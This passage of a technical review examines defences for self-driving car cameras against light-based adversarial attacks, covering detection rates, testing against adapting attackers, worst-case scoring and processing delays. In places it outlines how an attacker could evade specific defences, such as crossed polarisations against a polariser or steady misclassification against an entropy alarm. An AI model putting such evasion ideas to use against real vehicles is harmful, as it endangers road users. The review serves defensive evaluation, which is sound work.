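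When the original and repaired sign labels differ, the car can't keep both, because a speed limit can't be both 30 and 80. Always using the original label makes the repair useless, but always using the repaired label may replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, a follow-up to their work on flickering lamps. Their defence, GhostBuster (unrelated to the GhostBusters phantom detector), first checks each picture of a sign for coloured stripes along the sensor's rows. It sends only suspicious pictures to a repair network and the rest straight to the classifier.

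On real road images, the stripe check caught 95.9% of attacked signs and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean ones. A neural network tested as an alternative detector caught every attack in synthetic images like those it had trained on, but only 73.8% in real ones. The repair network corrected 70.8% of the real images that the classifier had misread. If detection and repair succeed independently, the defence success rate is about 68%.

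When the researchers ran clean road images through the repair network, the colours shifted slightly, but the classifier still identified all the images correctly. The design also limits the damage if either part fails. If the stripe check stops flagging images, the car behaves as it would without the defence, and a failure in the repair network affects only flagged images.

Other sensors can also serve as a backup, but Khan and colleagues warn in *SoK* that the software settling disagreements between them becomes a new weak point. They cite an attack in which specially made objects disturbed camera, LiDAR and radar at once and passed the checks between them. According to Vanderbilt University, even a fixed laser pattern aimed at the camera can interfere with how a car combines camera and LiDAR data.

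### Why existing attacks are not enough

Every defence assumes something about the injected light. Attackers who don't know about the defence have no reason to violate that assumption, so a test with existing attacks shows only that the defence stops attackers who aren't trying to get around it.

Guo and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They tested an alarm that reacts when the classifier keeps changing its answer, which it measures as entropy:

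entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of frames in a window that receive a particular label. The entropy is 0 if all 45 frames get the same label, and 1 if half are labelled 30 and half 80. The alarm triggers when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

A simple flicker attack hardly ever got past this alarm, but an attack designed to keep the wrong answer steady got past it in 73.3% of trials when the false-alarm rate was below 0.2%. A developer who tested only the simple attack would have thought the alarm was nearly perfect. A stricter threshold stopped more attacks but caused more false alarms on ordinary drives. About 30.3% of the steady attacks got through at a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, and 13.4% got through at a rate of 19.5%. The researchers estimated the false-alarm rates from simulated sequences of answers, so the figures for a real car could differ.

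Research on digital attacks has produced many similar surprises. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine recently published defences for image classifiers and broke six completely and one partly. They found that these seven had mostly obstructed the usual method of searching for an attack, without removing the model's weakness. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adapting attackers. Light is harder to control than the pixels of a digital file, so physical limits may protect some camera defences, but testers still have to show that those limits are real.

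### How to test against an adapting attacker

The LiDAR study *MirrorGuard* (2026) is a good model for testing a defence against adapting attackers. It detects phantom objects created with mirrors by checking whether they look darker to the LiDAR than the background at the same distance. *MirrorGuard* assumes an attacker who knows the complete design and could look for a brighter object to reflect. In its recordings, even a white car produced a phantom with only 0.135 times the background brightness, because a surface that is bright to the eye can be dark to a LiDAR. The study still tested a brighter phantom, raising its brightness in the data to about twice the recorded level, and the darkness test confirmed the phantom in all 18 simulated drives. On average, it found 81.6% of the phantom in simulation and 89.3% in real recordings.

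They also tested whether an attacker could place a phantom beside a real object so that the defence would delete the real one. Camera defences need the same kind of test, because an attacker may gain as much from using light to trigger a harmful repair or an unnecessary stop as from making the system misread a sign.

The assumption that testers should vary depends on the type of defence:

| Defence | Assumption to vary |
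|---|---|
| Polariser | The light is polarised in one direction |
| Infrared filter | The light is infrared |
| Exposure check | The light affects only one exposure in each set |
| Image repair | The damage resembles the training images and leaves some of the scene visible |
| Detector based on a cue | The light produces that cue |
| Check over time | Wrong answers change from frame to frame |
| Comparison of sensors | The attacker disturbs only one sensor |
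| Retrained model | New attacks resemble those used in training |
| Certificate | The light stays within the assumed area |

Tests should start from the original test conditions and change the assumption step by step, up to the physical limit. The point where the defence fails is more informative than a single success rate. Testers should search for harmful light using the whole defended system, including its filter and any fallback, because the light that fools the whole system may differ from the light that fools the model alone.

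### Which camera defences have faced such a test

Guo and colleagues' work on an entropy alarm comes closest to testing a defence against an adapting attacker, although they designed the attack to keep the wrong answer steady in general, not to beat a particular threshold. They tested GhostBuster itself on footage from their earlier driving trials, so the attacker could not adapt the light to the defence.

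Zhang and colleagues call Laser Shield robust to diverse attack conditions because they varied the sign, the laser's colour and the beam's direction. Their attacker can also choose any intensity, but they don't list polarisation among the attacker's choices. None of these variations tests the assumption that the light is polarised in one direction, and overlapping beams with crossed polarisations would break that assumption.

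According to *Invisible Reflections*, defences that look for suspicious patterns are generally vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Its own speckle detector is one such defence, but the study tested it only on images of the original laser attack and calls the test a proof of concept. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* likewise tests its shape-counting detector only against the attack it was built to stop. Chi and Msahli developed Laser Guard around two existing laser attacks, and the Vanderbilt detector targets fixed patterns.

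*PaniCar* argues, without testing it, that an attacker can't use carefully calculated disturbances against Caracetamol because nobody can apply them to real emergency lights. But an attacker can still choose the lamp, and the paper's own measurements show that the choice matters. One detector found the car in 90% of frames with a blue lamp, even at a confidence threshold of 0.9, but its confidence fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a red and blue lamp. The researchers added lights at random positions to some of the training images, to imitate an attacker who puts a lamp in a tree or on the ground, but they didn't search for the lamp and position that would defeat the finished defence.

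Some defences fail even against attackers who have not adapted to them. In the near-infrared study, training on attacked images and two kinds of image smoothing lowered the digital attack's success rate from 95.2% to between 61.8% and 67.7%. *LaserGuider* (2024) studies an attack that tampers with a model's training data so that a laser spot triggers a wrong answer. The researchers built a defence that was given the spot's colour and shape and painted over any matching area. The attack still succeeded more than 48% of the time because steep angles and changing light distorted the spot. The defence also mistook parts of signs for laser spots, which lowered accuracy on normal images by 14%.

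### Scoring the worst case

The defence success rate can miss an adapting attacker's best option. It counts only scenes in which the light fools the undefended model, but an attacker who knows the defence may choose light that is harmless without it and harmful with it. A better measure is the share of scenes that the defended model gets right under every light in the test:

worst-case success = scenes right under every tested light ÷ all scenes

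Suppose researchers test a defended model on the same 100 scenes under five kinds of light, and it gets 90 scenes right under each. Its average accuracy is 90%. If the same ten scenes fail every time, its worst-case accuracy is also 90%. But if each light causes errors in a different ten scenes, with no overlap, an attacker who picks the right light for each scene can cause errors in 50 of them, which reduces worst-case accuracy to 50%.

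Laser Shield has a similar weakness that its overall fault tolerance rate of 60% does not reflect. An attacker who knew the angle of a fixed polariser could align the beam's polarisation with it.

The defence's worst-case success cannot rise as researchers try more kinds of light, so any measured value is an upper limit on its success in those scenes against the best possible attack.

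## Computational cost and reaction time

The fourth requirement on a defence is that it adds almost no computation. But a car also loses time waiting for pictures and moving parts. Four quantities describe the cost:

- Arithmetic cost is the number of calculations per image, whatever computer does them.
- Latency is the time that one image spends in one component, such as a repair network.
- Throughput is the number of images that the system finishes per second.
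- End-to-end delay is the time from light reaching the camera to the car braking or steering.

High throughput doesn't guarantee a short delay. Suppose the software has four stages, each taking 30 milliseconds on its own processor. Every stage starts on a new image as soon as it passes on the last one, so the system delivers 33 results a second. But each result is based on an image that is 120 milliseconds old, and a car at 100 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time.

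This arrangement is called pipelining, and it raises only throughput. Running independent steps side by side also shortens the delay. *PhySense* uses both techniques.

Low throughput can cause a growing delay. The Tesla camera in *PaniCar* records 36 frames a second. Software that processes 27 frames a second falls behind by nine frames every second, so after ten seconds it has a backlog of 90 frames, which would take 3.3 seconds to process. The software has to discard old frames to keep up.

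### What the published times cover

These times come without a processor or an image size:

| Method | Time per image | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Laser Shield, energy calculation | 0.35 ms | 1 cm |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.66 ms | 2 cm |
| Pixel deflection | 8.1 ms | 23 cm |
| Diffusion model | 3.5 s | 97 m |
| Laser Guard, laser spots | about 24 ms | 0.7 m |
| Laser Guard, laser beams | about 57 ms | 1.6 m |

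Zhang and colleagues measured the first four. Their camera takes pictures of 8192 × 6144 pixels, but ResNet50 usually works on 224 × 224, which is about a thousandth as many pixels. If the 0.35 milliseconds is for the smaller size, the same calculation on a 1280 × 960 frame from the Tesla camera would take about 8.6 milliseconds. The diffusion model is a web service, so its 3.5 seconds may include the time to send the picture over the internet.

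The amount of arithmetic a defence needs predicts these running times poorly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the energy calculation and pixel deflection need a similar amount of arithmetic, yet pixel deflection took 23 times as long.

The times in *PaniCar* are easier to interpret because the researchers ran everything on the same two graphics cards:

| Method | RTX-3090 | RTX-6000 | Distance at 100 km/h |
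|---|---|---|---|
| HTNN | 18.6 ms | 12.3 ms | 0.3–0.5 m |
| Flare7K | 69.6 ms | 41.0 ms | 1.1–1.9 m |
| Flare7K++ | 69.8 ms | 40.3 ms | 1.1–1.9 m |
| ILFR | 167.4 ms | 102.9 ms | 2.9–4.7 m |
| Caracetamol's denoiser | 5 ms | 4 ms | 0.1 m |
| Denoiser and YOLOv3 | 26 ms | 20 ms | 0.6–0.7 m |
| Denoiser and Faster R-CNN | 37 ms | 30 ms | 0.8–1.0 m |

The RTX-6000 ran Flare7K++ 1.7 times as fast as the RTX-3090, but Caracetamol's denoiser only 1.25 times as fast, so no single factor converts times between the cards, let alone to a car's computer. The researchers therefore also give the denoiser's overhead as a percentage of the detector's own time, which was about 24–25% for YOLOv3 and 15–16% for Faster R-CNN on both cards.

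The four flare-removal methods processed images adapted from 1280 × 720 to 512 × 512 pixels. If processing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, HTNN would need about 65 milliseconds for a full-size image on the slower card. Smaller images are faster to process but lose detail in distant signs.

*PaniCar* describes Caracetamol as processing 30–50 frames a second, but Faster R-CNN with the denoiser reached only 27 on the slower card. The measured times also leave out the original detector, which Caracetamol keeps running on the untouched frame. If one card ran both detectors in turn, YOLOv3 would process 21 to 28 frames a second and Faster R-CNN 14 to 18. Running the detectors on separate processors would avoid this slowdown.

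All these times are averages. A carmaker also needs to know the slowest times, because if one frame in a hundred takes much longer to process, a camera running at 30 frames a second produces such a frame about every three seconds.

Other defences can't be compared in milliseconds. Cao and colleagues give no running time for SafeSign. Its six 64 × 64 pictures contain 2% as many pixels as one Tesla frame, which suggests a modest amount of computation, but the car first has to find and crop the sign. Nassi and colleagues call the networks in GhostBusters lightweight, and Vanderbilt University describes its 2026 detector as working in real time on a compact computer. "Real time" could mean 42 milliseconds per frame for one camera in *PaniCar* and 17 for another, because their frame rates differ. The infrared detector in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* mostly compares colour values near saturated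 areas, so it should need little computation.

### When a metre matters

At 100 km/h, a car 60 metres from a sign reaches it in 2.2 seconds. Laser Guard takes 57 milliseconds, less than 3% of that time. The diffusion model would finish 1.3 seconds after the car had passed the sign.

A short delay matters more if the car has only just enough room to stop for an obstacle. If it starts braking late, it hits the obstacle at this speed:

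impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × distance lost)

With hard braking at 7 m/s², a delay of 5 milliseconds leads to an impact at 5 km/h, a delay of 57 milliseconds to one at 17 km/h, and a delay of a third of a second to one at 41 km/h. With more room to stop, the same delays might do no harm.

*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) cites 100 milliseconds as the maximum delay for safety-critical applications. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. The figure comes from SAE J2735, a standard for messages between vehicles, so it isn't a limit for cameras. ILFR alone would take more than 100 milliseconds on both graphics cards.

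### The search behind 0.35 milliseconds

Laser Shield's energy calculation takes 0.35 milliseconds per picture, but the search needs a picture at every angle. Capturing ten pictures at 30 frames a second takes a third of a second, during which a car at about 100 km/h travels 9.3 metres. The ten calculations take 3.5 milliseconds in total, about 1% of the capture time.

Turning the filter takes more time. The rolling-shutter camera that Guo and colleagues attacked takes about 33 milliseconds to read a frame. At 30 frames a second, some of its rows are always collecting light, so the filter can't turn without affecting a picture. The software could use every second frame and turn the filter during the others. With a 10-millisecond exposure, that leaves about 24 milliseconds for each turn. The search then takes 20 frames, or 0.67 seconds, during which the car travels 18.5 metres.

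At the end, the motor has to return to the best angle, which can be 90 degrees away. The vision software could avoid this last wait by classifying the darkest of the ten pictures, although that picture might be several tenths of a second old.

The scene also changes during the search. A sign 40 metres away when the search starts is 31 metres away a third of a second later, and its image covers about 70% more pixels. The total energy can therefore change even if turning the filter has no effect.

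The published algorithm has no rule for when a search should begin. If the car starts one every second, a laser that comes on just after a search ends could go unfiltered for two-thirds of a second before the next search starts. That search takes another third of a second, so the total delay is one second, not counting the time the motor takes. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres in that second.

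In principle, three pictures are enough. According to Malus's law, the total brightness at filter angle θ follows a curve with three unknowns:

brightness = a + b cos 2θ + c sin 2θ

Pictures at 0, 45 and 90 degrees determine a, b and c, from which the software can calculate the darkest angle. For example, if a sign contributes 0.5 at every angle and a beam of brightness 4 is polarised at 30 degrees, the readings are 3.5, 4.2 and 1.5. The darkest angle is 120 degrees, which a search from 0 to 90 degrees would miss.

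Taking three pictures requires a tenth of a second, in which the vehicle travels 2.8 metres, and turning the filter adds more time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this three-picture shortcut. It requires plain brightness, because squaring the values adds more unknowns, and in their two test scenes plain brightness followed the expected curve less closely than RGB energy did. Saturation and movement would distort the curve further.

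### Waiting for six views

SafeSign also has to wait for six frames, which takes 0.2 seconds at 30 frames a second. A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time. The wait occurs only when the sign first comes into view, because after that the software can add each new frame and drop the oldest.

Cao and colleagues chose six pictures partly because more would take longer to process. The car moves less than a metre between frames, so six consecutive frames show almost the same view. If useful views have to be five metres apart, collecting six takes 25 metres, or 0.9 seconds. A car that first sees the sign from 60 metres away would then have 35 metres left.

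While SafeSign collects views, the ordinary recogniser can still read each frame. Laser Shield's search is riskier because the filter passes through angles that make the laser stand out more.

### Fixed filters and polarisation sensors

A fixed filter, such as an infrared-cut filter, needs neither computation nor a search. However, an infrared-cut filter weakens night vision. Removing it after dark would restore night vision but expose the camera to the attack in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, which works mainly at dawn and at night.

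A fixed polariser can be at the wrong angle to block a polarised beam, but several cameras with polarisers at different angles would reduce this problem. With three filters 60 degrees apart, at least one is always within 30 degrees of the angle that blocks the most light, and it lets through at most a quarter of the beam. Two filters at right angles are not enough, because a beam polarised halfway between them loses only half its light in each, the same share as daylight. The software also has to choose a camera and allow for its different position.

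A sensor with built-in polarisers at four angles avoids the search and requires only a few additions, two squares and a square root for each group of four pixels.

However, each angle gets only a quarter of the pixels, which lowers the resolution. In the camera that Bar-Shalom and colleagues modelled, a speed sign 51 metres away is 23 pixels wide. It would be about 12 pixels wide in the picture for each angle. If software couldn't recover the missing detail, the car would have to get within about 25 metres for the sign to be 23 pixels wide again. The car would lose roughly 26 metres, more than the 9.3 metres it travels while Laser Shield takes its ten pictures. The real loss should be smaller, because all four groups of pixels still record parts of the sign.

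### Running an expensive repair only after an alarm

A staged defence checks every image with a fast detector and repairs only those that trigger an alarm:

average time = alarm time + share of images flagged × repair time

If the detector takes 5 milliseconds per image and flags 1% of images for a repair that takes 100 milliseconds, the average processing time is 6 milliseconds per image. But each flagged image takes 105 milliseconds. Ten flagged frames in a row take 1.05 seconds to process, while the camera records them in 0.33 seconds. If the software queues them all, it falls 0.72 seconds behind, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 20 metres. Glare from a low sun could cause such a run without an attack.

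An attacker could also trigger alarms to slow the car's software. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that delay neural networks, describes DetStorm, which uses a projector to make a camera system report more objects. DetStorm delayed perception by up to 8.1 seconds, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 225 metres. Another attack, SlowTrack, made camera detection and tracking 28.4 times slower on average. Neither result was measured on a staged defence, but a defence whose workload depends on the scene could have the same weakness.

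The software can limit the delay by repairing only the newest frame, cropping it to the sign and stopping after a fixed time. Some attacked images would then go unrepaired, as also happens when the alarm fails to detect them. Caracetamol avoids this problem by running its denoiser on every frame, but this requires constant extra computation.

Cao and colleagues suggest that a future version of SafeSign could use a dynamic neural network, which runs only part of itself on each image. This lowers the average amount of computation, but an attacker could look for light that makes the network use more of its layers. Because a carmaker still needs a computer fast enough for the slowest case, a dynamic network may reduce electricity use more than it reduces the hardware required.

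### Fitting a defence to a car

Zhang and colleagues' laboratory setup has a polariser 50.4 millimetres across on a motorised rotator. Each protected camera on a car would need such a device or a smaller version. Cao and colleagues object that adding filters requires changes to existing hardware and raises costs. *PaniCar* also opts for software, partly so that the defence can run on existing cars with a single camera.

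A software defence needs spare computing power. At 36 frames a second, the Tesla camera in *PaniCar* leaves 27.8 milliseconds to process each frame. If a car's processor already spends 26 milliseconds on detection, adding a 5-millisecond denoiser makes it drop frames. The carmaker would then have to shrink the images, use a faster detector or replace the computer.
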